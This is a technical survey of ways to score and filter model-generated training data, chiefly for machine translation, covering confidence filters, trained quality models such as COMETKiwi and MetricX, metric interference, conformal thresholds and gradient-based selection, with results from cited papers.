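In *Learning Paraphrastic Sentence Embeddings from Back-Translated Bitext*, Wieting, Mallinson and Gimpel (2017) trained models to represent sentences as vectors, with similar vectors for similar meanings. They took English sentences with existing Czech, French or German translations and used a translation system to turn those translations back into English. Each original sentence and its back-translation formed a training pair. One of their filters scored each back-translation by the translation system's average log-probability per token and kept pairs that scored above a cut-off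 tuned on separate data. Every model was trained on 24,000 pairs, so the model trained on randomly selected pairs was a proper control.

The filter did no better than choosing pairs at random. On 22 tests of sentence similarity, the two kinds of student scored 66.6 and 65.4 with the filter and 66.9 and 65.5 with random pairs. Keeping only translations of at most ten tokens raised the scores to 67.3 and 66.0. The filter may have failed partly because students learn little about paraphrase from near-identical sentences, even when the translation is perfect. The system was translating sentences from its own training data, so its most confident outputs may often have been close to the originals.

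In *Confidence through Attention*, Rikters and Fishel (2017) trained translation systems, which is closer to the usual purpose of filtering. They scored each translation using attention weights, which measure how strongly each output token draws on each source token. The score fell when source tokens received too little or too much total attention, or when tokens' attention was widely scattered. They translated millions of news sentences, kept the better-scoring half, and added it to their existing human translations.

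| Test BLEU | Human translations only | With all generated data | With the half chosen by attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Latvian | 11.90 | 13.50 | 12.76 |
| Latvian–English | 12.40 | 13.81 | 14.83 |
| English–German | 20.11 | 22.68 | 23.16 |
| German–English | 26.26 | 29.35 | 29.47 |

The filter improved translation in three directions and worsened it in one. The paper's headline gain of 2.22 BLEU was measured on 200 Latvian–English development sentences, and the gain on the full test set was 1.02. The paper does not compare the filtered data with a random subset, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from selection.

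It is also unclear whether the filter worked by finding better translations. When Rikters and Fishel asked native speakers of Latvian to compare pairs of translations, the attention score agreed with them only slightly more often than it disagreed for English–Latvian. For Latvian–English, where the filter helped most, it disagreed more often than not. Fomicheva and colleagues later noticed a similar mismatch. The variance of a translation's log-probability across runs with dropout was one of their weaker predictors of human ratings, with correlations between 0.16 and 0.36. Yet other researchers had found it among the best scores for weighting back-translated training data.

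## Scoring examples with a trained quality model

Confidence scores come from the model that generated the data, so a confidence filter lets through errors to which the generator assigns high confidence. A quality model is a separate model trained on labelled examples to tell good outputs from bad ones. It can catch these errors, but someone has to supply the labels, and it tends to miss faults that the labels don't record.

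### Building a quality model

Suppose a translation model has produced English versions of a million German sentences, and a developer wants to keep the best. She labels a few thousand of them, for instance with a translator's rating. She then trains a model to predict the label from the German sentence and its translation, usually starting from a pretrained model that already handles both languages. She leaves some labelled examples out of training and checks whether the model's predictions agree with their labels. If they do, she runs the quality model on all million translations and ranks them by predicted label.

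If the labels are numerical, the quality model is a regressor, trained to reduce the squared error $(y-\hat y)^2$ between the label $y$ and the prediction $\hat y$. If the labels are yes/no, it is a classifier that outputs a probability $p$ of "yes", trained to reduce $-\log p$ for examples labelled "yes" and $-\log(1-p)$ for those labelled "no".

Good agreement on the held-out examples can be misleading. Some German sentences are so easy that nearly every translation of them is good, so a model can predict ratings fairly well from the German alone. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, used such a model to find difficult texts for the yearly contest at WMT, the main machine translation conference. If the model were used as a filter, it would keep bad translations of easy sentences and throw out good translations of hard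 ones. The developer can test for this by checking whether her quality model correctly ranks several translations of the same sentence.

### What the labels measure

Labels for translation are easy to get if people have already translated some sentences. The developer runs the generator on those sentences, computes BLEU against the human translations, and trains a model to predict that score without seeing the human translation. Zhang and colleagues tested a BLEU predictor that works this way.

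Such labels have the same faults as BLEU. "The sitting is not closed" means the opposite of the reference "The sitting is closed", but shares four of its five words and two of its four two-word sequences with it. That is more overlap than the correct translation "The meeting is closed" has. A quality model trained on these labels can learn to recognise translations that are wrong throughout, but the labels do little to teach it to recognise small, serious errors.

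Translation companies have another source of labels in post-edits, which are machine translations that a person has corrected. Hämmerl, Bretschner and Wuebker (2026), in *LocQE*, used them in two ways. They scored each machine translation by its overlap with the corrected version, and lowered the score where a major error had changed only a few characters. They also trained the model to rank the corrected version above the original, using the loss

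$$\max\big(0,\; m-(s^{+}-s^{-})\big)$$

where $s^{+}$ is the score of the corrected version, $s^{-}$ is the score of the original, and the margin $m$ is 0.02. If the two scores are 0.80 and 0.79, the loss is 0.01. Once the gap reaches 0.02, the loss is zero and the pair has no further effect.

In question answering, the obvious label is whether the answer is correct. The developer runs the generator on questions with known answers, labels each output as right or wrong, and trains a classifier on the results. The comparison has to be lenient, because exact match would mark "engineer Gustave Eiffel" wrong if the known answer were "Gustave Eiffel". The classifier may catch a confident wrong answer, but the labels cover only correctness, so they can't teach it to detect pointless questions or correct answers reached by bad reasoning. When the generator also wrote the question, there is no known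 answer, so developers often use round-trip consistency instead, checking whether a question-answering model returns the same answer.

Authorship labels need no raters, because the developer knows which texts people wrote and which a model wrote. Zhang and colleagues tested an authorship classifier alongside their BLEU predictor. Its filter keeps the generated examples that look most human, so it might preserve unusual wording that a confidence filter discards. But it can also keep mistranslations that sound natural and discard correct translations that are plainly worded. The classifier may also rely on something irrelevant, such as the style of quotation marks, or the subject matter if the human texts cover different topics from the generated ones.

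Training a quality model to predict reference similarity, answer correctness or authorship requires real examples, which the student could also train on. Using them for a quality model makes most sense when real data is scarce and generated data is plentiful. A few thousand human translations are too few to train a good translation model from scratch, but they may be enough to train a model that recognises bad translations. To measure what the filter adds, the developer should also give the same real examples to the student trained on unfiltered data.

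### Human ratings of translations

WMT has collected human ratings of machine translations for many years. Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025), in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, describe three kinds.

| Rating | Method | Scale | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct assessment | One overall score, mostly from non-experts | 0 to 100 | Nearly 50 language pairs, 2015–2023 |
| Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) | Professional translators mark errors, usually 1 point if minor and 5 if major | From 0 upwards, lower is better | 7 language pairs, since 2020 |
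| Error Span Annotation | Experts mark errors, then give an overall score | 0 to 100 | Since 2024 |

Direct assessments are cheap but noisy, partly because some raters are stricter than others. Researchers usually correct for differences in strictness by subtracting each rater's mean and dividing by that rater's standard deviation. MQM ratings are much better but much more expensive. Adding more ratings doesn't always help. For *MetricX-24* (2024), Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues left out the 2021 direct assessments of translations into English and the 2020 MQM ratings because their model did better without them.

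The best-known quality model for translation is COMETKiwi, which Rei, Treviso and colleagues (2022) introduced in *CometKiwi*. A pretrained multilingual network takes the source and the translation together as input, and a second, small network turns the first network's internal representation into a score. The developers first trained the model on 657,000 direct assessments in 24 language pairs, with human references as extra input, and then adapted it to work without references.

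A single COMETKiwi model correlated more strongly with human ratings than log-probability per token did in all six translation directions in which Fomicheva and colleagues tested confidence. Its correlations ranged from 0.55 to 0.86, compared with 0.21 to 0.65 for log-probability. The comparison is rough because one set of figures is rank correlations and the other is Pearson correlations, and the test sentences may differ. COMETKiwi had also been trained on ratings for these directions. *Scaling up COMETKIWI* (Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2023) reports that larger models in the same family gained up to 10 more points of rank correlation.

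Google trains its recent MetricX models first on direct assessments, then on a mixture of these and MQM ratings. The 2025 version starts from Gemma 3, a 12-billion-parameter language model, and can predict either an MQM score or an overall score. Juraska and colleagues tested whether it could pick the better of two translations of the same text. Without a reference, it agreed with human raters on 55% to 69% of pairs in three language directions, with ties as a third possible outcome. It is therefore still quite unreliable for choosing between individual translations, though removing only the worst part of a pool is easier.

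Quality models also miss errors that are rare in their training data. The systems in WMT contests seldom return an empty translation, so a model may never learn that empty translations are bad. Juraska and colleagues paired ordinary translations with deliberately damaged ones and counted how often MetricX-24 gave the damaged one the worse score. When fine-tuned on MQM ratings alone, it did so for 51% of empty translations, which is close to chance, 69% of translations with missing text, and 81% of fluent but unrelated translations. Adding a small number of synthetic examples of such faults to the training data raised these figures to 94%, 96% and 99%, but detection of missing punctuation hardly improved. These results are for the version that also reads a human reference, but the paper reports similar trends without one.

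Vajda, Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja (2025), in *Improving LLMs for Machine Translation Using Synthetic Preference Data*, found that a Slovene language model made language or formatting errors in 12% of its translations of Wikipedia articles. They caught wrong-language outputs with a language identifier, and treated a translation as cut off if it had less than half as many characters as the source. It is sensible to apply simple rules like these before any quality model. *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (2024) lists empty text and the wrong language among the known problems of COMET, which is closely related to COMETKiwi but also reads a reference translation.

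### New generators, languages and subjects

A quality model learns which features accompanied low ratings in its training data, but bad outputs from a different generator may have different features. If most bad translations in the training data were also clumsy, the model may treat fluency as a sign of accuracy and so overrate a large language model's fluent but inaccurate translations. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports that current metrics still fail on fluent but irrelevant text, give erratic scores to low-quality output, and correlate poorly with human ratings for languages with little data.

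Performance also varies a lot between languages. The single COMETKiwi model had a rank correlation of 0.86 for Romanian–English but only 0.35 for English–Japanese, a direction for which the contest supplied no official training data. Fine-tuning on 500 rated examples per direction helped a little, raising English–Czech, for example, from 0.52 to 0.55. MetricX-24 quickly got worse on other languages when its developers fine-tuned it on MQM ratings, which covered only four language pairs. Adding one direct assessment for every four MQM ratings largely fixed this.

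New subject matter causes similar problems. COMETKiwi was trained mainly on news and encyclopedia text, and Hämmerl and colleagues found that it was much worse at identifying the better translation of commercial text such as product documentation and interface labels. In one example, an error in a seven-digit number lowered the translation's score only from 85.91 to 85.57. In another, the source contained a blank for the reader to fill in, and a translation that wrongly filled it scored 84.20, while the correct one scored 78.89. Fine-tuning on 10,000 scored translations and 5,000 pairs from post-edits narrowed the gap considerably, but teaching the model to catch rare errors again required made-up training examples.

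A developer who downloads a quality model should test it on a few hundred labelled outputs from her own generator, in the language and subject she is working with.

### Judging the student with the metric that chose its data

Suppose a developer selects training data with COMETKiwi and then scores the student with it too. The score may rise because the student translates better, or because the student has picked up habits that COMETKiwi overrates. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) call this metric interference in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*.

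They fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a small Google language model, on 80,000 sentence pairs from a pool of 10 million. One student was trained on a random selection, and the others on the pairs ranked highest by COMETKiwi, MetricX or xCOMET, a relative of COMETKiwi that also marks errors. The pool came from OPUS, a public collection of translated texts, rather than from model output generated for the study. In the English–Chinese results below, COMET and BLEURT are trained metrics that use a reference translation, and chrF compares character sequences with a reference. Lower scores are better only for MetricX.

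| Data chosen by | chrF | BLEU | COMET | BLEURT | COMETKiwi | xCOMET | MetricX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 24.36 | 21.70 | 76.78 | 59.71 | 67.79 | 69.47 | 3.93 |
| COMETKiwi | 26.57 | 26.16 | 79.28 | 62.73 | 72.99 | 73.23 | 2.59 |
| xCOMET | 26.13 | 24.16 | 77.51 | 59.05 | 68.54 | 74.75 | 3.30 |
| MetricX | 24.04 | 23.07 | 78.74 | 61.87 | 72.08 | 73.81 | 2.44 |

Each filter produced the student that scored best on the filter's own metric. The student trained on data chosen by reference-free xCOMET also scored best on the version of xCOMET that uses a reference, and the same was true for MetricX. Compared with random selection, MetricX filtering improved scores on every trained metric but slightly lowered chrF.

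For English–German, xCOMET filtering made results worse by most measures. It cut chrF from 50.75 to 39.61 and BLEU from 21.03 to 16.17. But the xCOMET score rose from 61.23 to 63.00, so a developer who checked only that score would have concluded that the filter worked.

English–Chinese was the only language pair in which all three filters' students led on the metric used to select their data. For German–English, the students trained on data selected with xCOMET and MetricX each scored worse than the student trained on randomly selected data, as measured by the reference-free metric used to select their data.

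COMETKiwi filtering, by contrast, improved all nine scores in all four directions tested. Pombal and colleagues say interference makes it hard to tell which filter is best, but COMETKiwi filtering also gave the highest chrF and BLEU in every direction, and neither metric was used to select the training data. This is fairly good evidence for COMETKiwi, though the paper has no human ratings of the students' translations.

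The filters also chose very different data. Two random selections of 80,000 pairs from 10 million would share about 640. The COMETKiwi and MetricX selections shared nearly 4,800, but that was only 6% of each. The xCOMET and MetricX selections shared only about 30. When a filter keeps less than 1% of a pool, the metric's peculiarities probably have a large effect on which pairs it keeps.

Interference also appears when the pool consists of generated translations. In *TranslatePsy-AfriSLM*, Gritta, Lambert and colleagues (2026) used a model to translate English text into 19 African languages. To compare quality models, they fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter model on the 2 million examples per language that each one scored highest. Compared with random selection, filtering with MetricX improved MetricX by 13.3% but lowered chrF++, a variant of chrF that also counts words, by 0.16%. Filtering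 with SSA-COMET, a metric built for African languages, improved SSA-COMET by 4.85% and chrF++ by 1.22%. Because no single filter was best on every metric, they combined three quality models for their final data.

### Independent checks

Many researchers try to avoid interference by selecting data with one trained metric and testing with another. This helps less than one might expect because trained metrics often learn from the same human ratings and start from similar pretrained networks, so they can share errors.

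In a simple model of this effect, the metric that selects the data gives each example the score $S_1 = Q + B + E_1$, and a second metric gives it $S_2 = Q + B + E_2$. Here $Q$ is true quality, $B$ is a bias that both metrics share, and $E_1$ and $E_2$ are each metric's own error. If $Q$, $B$ and $E_1$ are independent and vary in the same way, selecting examples with high $S_1$ raises the average of all three equally. When the average $S_1$ rises by 6 points, average true quality rises by 2, but the average $S_2$ rises by 4. A student trained on these examples can pick up some of the bias along with the quality.

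Hämmerl and colleagues cite evidence that real metrics behave somewhat like this. Human raters' errors are mostly independent, so averaging several raters removes much of the noise, whereas different metrics tend to make the same errors. Correlations between metrics are harder to interpret, because two accurate metrics should agree anyway. In Pombal and colleagues' English–Chinese data, COMETKiwi correlated at 0.62 with reference-free MetricX and at 0.35 with chrF. BLEU and chrF correlated at 0.94 with each other, so reporting both adds little.

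Researchers can easily mistake interference between related metrics for better translation. In *Improving Translation Quality by Selecting Better Data for LLM Fine-Tuning*, de Mello and Takada (2025) chose 1,000 Japanese–English pairs with COMETKiwi and another 1,000 with a method that favours unusual words. One model scored higher on COMET with the COMETKiwi selection (0.727 against 0.715) but lower on BLEU (14.4 against 16.8). De Mello and Takada interpret the COMET gain as a sign that COMETKiwi selects for meaning, but COMET's close relationship to COMETKiwi could also explain it. The results of the paper's larger experiment are hard to rely on because they include identical scores for different models.

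The evidence from human ratings concerns a stronger form of interference, in which a metric chooses among a model's candidate translations when the model is used. Pombal and colleagues generated 20 candidates for each text and used COMET to choose one. For English–Chinese, the COMET score rose from 87.2 to 88.4 while chrF fell from 43.2 to 39.8. In WMT's 2024 contest, a system that used COMET this way ranked first in every language pair by automatic metrics, but not by human ratings. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, also found that trained metrics overestimate the quality of such translations. Their human raters scored translations higher when several metrics together made the choice than when one did.

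WMT's organisers warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) that automatic scores may favour systems that use a quality model to choose their outputs. Kocmi and colleagues report that one system came first on automatic metrics in all but one language pair but did considerably worse with human raters. The distortion is probably smaller when a quality model is used for filtering, because filtering affects the student only through its training data.

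Metrics that don't learn from human ratings, such as chrF, can provide a useful warning. If COMETKiwi rises while chrF clearly drops, a developer should be suspicious of the gain. But chrF penalises good translations that differ from the reference, so a drop in chrF alone doesn't prove that quality fell. In Pombal and colleagues' comparisons involving the COMET-based system from 2024, chrF had an accuracy of 0.60 at ranking systems as human raters did, compared with 0.83 for COMET despite its bias. A correction that estimates the COMET score from several other metrics did no better overall, and only slightly better among the strongest systems. In the 2025 contest, however, Lavie and colleagues found that chrF and two other simple reference-based metrics outranked the trained ones on individual texts. They call the result surprising and do not yet have a full explanation.

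Human ratings are the best check on translation quality. Raters should compare translations from a student trained on the filtered data with those from a student trained on a random sample of the same size, without knowing which is which. A few hundred sentences may be enough to show a large difference.

Task results can also serve as a check if they don't depend on the quality model. A developer can measure exact match or F1 on real test questions for question answering, or count easily verified errors for translation. Vajda and colleagues trained their Slovene model to favour translations that COMETKiwi scored higher, and to avoid outputs that were in the wrong language or badly formatted. They reported a COMET gain of about 0.04 over the original model, but this is weak evidence because they had used COMETKiwi to help choose the training data. The drop in language and formatting errors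 from 12% to 0.8% is more convincing, although the remaining translations may still be inaccurate.

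## Choosing which examples to keep, and how many

Once the examples are scored, the developer still has to choose a rule for turning the scores into the student's training set, and usually also how much of the pool to keep.

### Five ways to use a score

The simplest rule is to discard every example that scores below a threshold. The number kept then depends on the generator and the subject matter, so a threshold that worked for one generator can let through nearly everything from another. Keeping the top half of the pool, or the top $k$ examples, fixes the amount in advance. But the top-half rule keeps half of the pool even when almost all of it is correct or almost all of it is wrong.

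A third option is to generate several outputs for each input and keep the best one. Generating four translations of every sentence takes about four times as much computation as generating one, and some translation researchers have generated as many as 256.

The developer can also keep every example and give the better ones more influence. If $\ell_i$ is the student's loss on example $i$ and $w_i$ is a weight computed from its score, the student minimises

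$$\frac{\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

A translation with weight 0.5 counts half as much as one with weight 1, and a threshold is the special case in which every weight is 0 or 1. Weighting is gentler than a threshold only if many scores fall well between 0 and 1. For a generator like Qwen3-4B, whose confidence values were nearly all close to 0 or 1, the two rules would have almost the same effect.

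The last option is to train on every example, in order of score. Starting with the best examples lets the student learn the basics from clean data, but training then ends on the worst ones. In Li and Zou's result for linear regression, the error floor disappeared when the reliable data came last, which suggests putting the best examples at the end.

### Choosing outputs and choosing inputs

Keeping the best of several translations of each sentence selects among outputs and leaves every source sentence in the training set. Keeping translations that score above a threshold, or the top-scoring half, usually involves comparing translations of different sentences, so it also selects among inputs and favours those that are easy for the generator.

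Suppose a generator translates 800 short sentences and 200 long ones, and the developer keeps the 500 translations with the highest log-probability per token. The long sentences contain more names and ambiguous constructions, so most of their translations score too low to be kept.

| | In the pool | Correct in the pool | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short sentences | 800 | 680 | 480 |
| Long sentences | 200 | 140 | 20 |

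If 470 of the 500 kept translations are correct, the filter has raised accuracy from 82% to 94%. But it has also cut the share of long sentences from 20% to 4% and thrown out at least 120 correct translations of long sentences. A student trained on this set may do worse on long sentences than one trained on the unfiltered pool.

The developer could instead keep the top half of each length group, which gives 400 short sentences and 100 long ones. This preserves the balance only for features she thought to group by. Or she could pick 500 sentences at random, translate each twice and keep the translation the model is more confident in. That also takes 1,000 translations, and on average it preserves the share of every kind of sentence, including kinds she never thought of. However, it keeps a bad translation when both attempts are bad, and it still favours common wording in the output.

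Quality models add their own length bias. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Penalizing Length*, took professional translations they considered error-free and joined consecutive passages from the same document, which should leave quality unchanged. Going from one passage to five lowered COMETKiwi's score by 1.5 to 5.6 points out of 100, depending on the language, and MetricX-24's by 4 to 8 points. They traced the MetricX penalty to its training data, which contained few long translations without errors. The bias was less consistent when the metrics scored two equally good translations of the same text. COMETKiwi scored the shorter one higher in 50.4% of cases when translating out of English and 60.4% when translating into English, where 50% means no length bias.

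The inputs that a confidence filter removes may be the most useful ones. *Self-Training Sampling with Monolingual Data Uncertainty for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) describes a way to choose the sentences that a translation system translates and then learns from. In large English–German and English–Chinese experiments, training on sentences with relatively high uncertainty produced clearly better models than training on random sentences, and improved the prediction of rare words.

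### Quality and quantity

Even a good filter leaves the student with less data. In a simple model, the student's avoidable error is $Ae^2 + B/n$, where $e$ is the share of wrong examples, $n$ is the number of examples, and $A$ and $B$ are constants. The first term comes from learning mistakes, the second from having too little data. Suppose a filter keeps half the pool and lowers the share of wrong examples from 20% to 10%. With $A = 1$ and $B = 100$, the errors are:

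| Size of pool | Unfiltered | Filtered |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05 | 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.04 + 0.10 = 0.14 | 0.01 + 0.20 = 0.21 |

In this model, removing errors pays off when data is plentiful and backfires when it is scarce.

*SPARQ* (Havrilla, Hughes and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite pattern, but its filter removed easy examples rather than wrong ones. A 27-billion-parameter model wrote new mathematics problems with answers, and a 9-billion-parameter student tried each problem 16 times. A problem's solve rate is the share of those attempts that matched the intended answer. The researchers kept problems with solve rates between 0.1 and 0.9 and trained the student on its own successful solutions. This raised the student's accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 38% to 47%.

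Easy problems produce more successful solutions, so they dominated the training set. To reduce their share, Havrilla and colleagues removed 75% of the solutions to problems with a solve rate of at least 0.5. With 100,000 generated problems, this improved accuracy by 0.075%. With 300,000, it cut the training set from 500,000 solutions to 350,000 and lowered accuracy. They suggest that easy problems crowded out hard ones in the smaller pool, while the larger pool already contained enough hard ones. A gain of 0.075% is too small to mean much, so the experiment is better evidence that such a filter can hurt accuracy than that it can improve it.

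Their comparisons at equal size are more informative. These used one solution per problem and training sets of 4,096 to 32,768 examples. At the largest size, a student trained on mostly hard problems scored over 2.5 points higher than one trained on mostly easy ones. Selecting for both difficulty and a wide range of mathematical skills worked best. The resulting student scored 45.5% with about 32,000 examples, only 1.5 points below the best student trained on 500,000. On AIME, a harder competition, a student trained on examples selected for variety alone solved 25% of problems within 96 attempts, compared with 19% for random selection.

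The harder problems were also more likely to have a wrong intended answer, according to checks by a stronger model. So this filter probably added errors to the training data and still produced a better student.

Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025), in *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, give a theory of when to keep hard examples. They analyse a linear classifier trained on labels from a generator, with a second model estimating how hard each example is, meaning how close it lies to the boundary between the two classes. They prove that when data is plentiful, the fraction kept is fixed and the second model is nearly perfect, it is best to keep the hardest examples if the generator is also nearly perfect, and the easiest if the generator is poor. A poor generator's labels are least reliable near the boundary, which is probably why the hard examples make the classifier worse.

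They also found that keeping only a small set of hard examples beat keeping everything when the generator was strong and data was abundant. With a poor generator or little data, keeping everything worked best. *Hard Way, The Only Way* (2026) proves that the best rule keeps roughly the hardest examples when there are many examples relative to the number of input dimensions, and the easiest when there are few.

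Dohmatob and colleagues apply the theory to language models trained on worked solutions. One model scored 56.7% on AIME 2024 after training on 1,000 selected examples and 53.3% after training on all 59,000 in the pool, a difference of one question out of 30. On the hardest AIME questions, where the theory treats the generator as weak, training on 1,000 examples gave 28.4%, 10,000 gave 52.1% and a million gave 64.9%. This fits the theory, but the training sets came from different projects and differed in more than size.

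### Thresholds from conformal prediction

Developers often choose a filtering threshold by trial and error. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, computes one from a small set of carefully checked examples, with a guaranteed limit on how often too many bad outputs get through. *Filtering with Confidence* (Wu, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to generated training data.

The method needs a cheap judge that scores every output and an expensive judge that also scores the outputs for a random subset of inputs. For each input in this subset, the developer finds the lowest cutoff on the cheap judge's score that lets through no more than an allowed number of bad outputs. Suppose the cheap judge scores five outputs at 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4, and the expensive judge rejects only the one at 0.7. If the developer allows no bad outputs, the cutoff is just above 0.7, and she also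 loses the good outputs at 0.6 and 0.4.

She then sorts the cutoffs and takes one near the top. With 100 checked inputs and a target of 90%, standard conformal prediction uses the 91st lowest. If a new input comes from the same distribution as the checked ones, this cutoff has at most a 10% chance of letting through more bad outputs than allowed.

A single cutoff strict enough for subjects where the cheap judge is unreliable is stricter than necessary for the others. The last step therefore computes a separate cutoff for each input, giving more weight to checked inputs that resemble it, but this makes the guarantee approximate.

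In one test, the student had to predict a diagnosis from a description of symptoms. GPT-4.1 nano wrote five additional sentences for each of 853 descriptions. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored all the sentences, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 500 of them. Across this task and two others, classifying abstracts by topic and tweets by emotion, the filtered data improved results by up to 3 percentage points compared with using no generated data. Unfiltered data helped with diagnoses but not with abstracts or tweets.

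Adaptive cutoffs gave the highest average accuracy in a small image test in which half of the added images were deliberately bad. Accuracy was 78.6% without added images, 80.2% with all of them, 76.3% with a single conformal cutoff and 82.3% with adaptive cutoffs. These are averages of five runs with standard deviations of up to 5.5 points, so the ranking is uncertain.

The guarantee covers only what the expensive judge rates as bad, and it does not ensure a better student. An adaptive cutoff is also strictest where the cheap judge is least reliable. If those inputs are the unusual ones, the method removes them just as a plain confidence filter does.

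### Choosing by gradients during training

An example's usefulness can change as the student learns, so the FROST method (Wu, Lakdawala and colleagues, 2026, *Let Training Guide Selection*) scores generated examples during training. The score is based on whether learning from an example would also reduce the student's error on real data.

FROST scores a generated example by comparing its gradient with the gradient on real data. An example's gradient is a list of how the loss on that example would change if each of the student's parameters increased slightly, and a training step moves the parameters in the opposite direction. If the two gradients are similar, a step that reduces the loss on the generated example should also reduce it on the real data. FROST multiplies the gradients entry by entry and adds up the results. With a real gradient of (2, 1), a generated example with gradient (1,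 1) scores 2 + 1 = 3, and one with gradient (−1, 1) scores −2 + 1 = −1. The negative score means that a small step on the second example would make the student worse on real data.

For about the first 5% of training, the student learns only from real data while FROST collects scores for comparison. After that, each step combines a batch of real examples with a batch of generated ones. FROST updates a running average of the real gradients, scores each generated example against it, and averages these scores over the batch. It then computes

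$$z = \frac{\text{average score of this batch} - \text{mean of recent batches}}{\text{standard deviation of recent batches}}$$

In the public tests, the student trained on the whole batch if $z$ was between −0.025 and 1. Otherwise, FROST removed the lowest-scoring quarter of the batch and any examples with extremely high scores. To save computation, it used only the gradients of the model's last layer.

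In the language test, each student was a model with 0.5 billion parameters, fine-tuned to turn questions into database queries. The data consisted of 8,659 human-written examples and four times as many generated ones. Every student trained on all the human-written examples, and each selection method removed 20.4% of the generated ones.

| Generated data | Correct queries (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 57.1 |
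| All | 64.8 |
| Random subset | 64.1 |
| Largest gradients | 64.2 |
| GREATS, an earlier gradient method | 65.3 |
| FROST | 65.7 |

Most of the benefit came from adding generated data at all. The test has about 1,000 questions, so FROST beat the full pool by about nine questions and beat GREATS by about four.

Selection mattered more when the generated data was harmful. In a commercial system at Meta that predicts responses to advertisements, adding all the generated examples increased a measure of prediction error by 0.211%. Removing a random 30% of them reduced the increase to 0.118%, while removing the 36% that FROST selected brought the error 0.096% below its level without generated data. Wu and colleagues cite earlier industrial work that treated a change of 0.02% as significant.

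The upper limit on $z$ is there because moderate-scoring batches worked better than the highest-scoring ones. In an image test, batches with $z$ above 1 improved the student faster at first, but after 30 steps they gave an accuracy of 57.2%, compared with 59.9% for moderate batches.

### The case for reducing confident text

Some researchers think the data should include less text that a model predicts with high confidence. A student that already gives a token a probability of 0.99 has a loss of only $-\ln 0.99 \approx 0.01$ on it, so it has little left to learn from that token. Repeated training on such text may also crowd out rare words and constructions.

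In *How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on mixtures of human text and synthetic textbook-style text. Performance fell as the synthetic share rose. Selecting the synthetic examples whose word patterns most resembled human text did not help, because the synthetic text lacked the unusual passages found in human writing and selection could not add them.

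Their alternative, ToEdit, starts from human text. Llama-3-8B computes the probability of every token, and wherever this is at least 0.99, ToEdit draws a new token from the model's eight most likely options. It leaves the other tokens unchanged. OLMo-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model, averaged 40.9 after further training on edited biomedical text and 38.8 after training on the original. Llama-3-8B averaged 56.5 with the edited text and 56.0 with the original. Gains in fine-tuning ranged from 0.25 to 0.47 points.

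It is not clear why this works. If ToEdit samples in proportion to the model's probabilities, a token with a probability of 0.99 has at most a 1% chance of changing, so the edited text should be nearly identical to the original. A comparison of editing rules is easier to interpret. Replacing tokens with probabilities of at most 0.1 gave a lower average (35.7) than replacing high-probability ones (38.7), which suggests that people's less predictable words are worth keeping.

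Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025), in *FORTIFAI*, leave the text alone and change the loss. If the student gives the correct token a probability $p$, their truncated cross-entropy is

$$\text{loss} = \begin{cases} -\ln p & \text{if } p \le \gamma \\ 0 & \text{if } p > \gamma \end{cases}$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, the student learns nothing from tokens it already predicts with more than 90% probability. Models tend to assign unusually high probability to text they generated themselves, so this cutoff reduces the influence of such text without anyone having to identify it.

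They trained 1-billion-parameter models in rounds. In each round, the latest model regenerated the earlier data, and they added some new human text. After five rounds on Wikipedia text, Llama averaged 61.1% on three tests with the truncated loss and 59.4% with the ordinary one. But the truncated loss already led, 67.8% to 65.9%, before any generated text entered the training data. Gemma showed the same pattern. Much of the benefit may therefore have little to do with model collapse.

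The evidence for a specific protection comes from questions about the data that the models had regenerated most often. On these questions, accuracy took longer to fall below 75% with the truncated loss, by a factor that the paper gives as 2.3 in one place and 1.7 in another. The threshold $\gamma$ also needs care, because in a simulation with a bell curve, $\gamma = 0.85$ slowed the loss of variety, but $\gamma = 0.80$ could make the spread grow without limit.

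The strongest evidence against selecting the most probable text comes from an older paper, *Understanding Back-Translation at Scale* (2018). Edunov, Ott and colleagues trained English–German systems on 5.2 million human translations and 24 million generated pairs, in which a model had translated human-written German into English. They varied how this model chose its words and measured how predictable the resulting English was to a separate language model.

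| How the model produced the English | Perplexity of the English | BLEU of the student |
|---|---|---|
| No generated pairs | – | 31.00 |
| Beam search (most probable translation) | 72 | 31.78 |
| Sampling from the ten most likely words | 87 | 32.94 |
| Sampling from all words | 500 | 33.51 |
| Beam search, then random deletions, blanks and swaps | 2,824 | 33.43 |

Human English had a perplexity of 75. The most probable translations improved the student model least, although the sampled ones contained more mistakes, such as a "Mr President" that was not in the German source. In a separate test that started from 640,000 human-translated sentence pairs, adding sampled translations gave 83% of the improvement that human translations of the same sentences gave on news, and 67% on mixed text.

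*Generalizing Back-Translation in Neural Machine Translation* (2019) reports better results from sampling that excluded low-probability outputs, so very unlikely words were probably not what made sampling useful. It attributes the worse results of unrestricted sampling partly to label smoothing, a common training technique that gives every word a little probability, even absurd ones.

### When to favour confident text

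Confident text is the better choice when errors are the larger problem. When Edunov and colleagues reduced the human translations to 80,000 pairs, the model that produced the English scored 13.5 BLEU, compared with 28.3 with the full data, and confident text from beam search worked better than sampled text. Similarly, Dohmatob and colleagues proved a theorem in which easy examples are best when the generator is poor and hard ones are best when it is strong.

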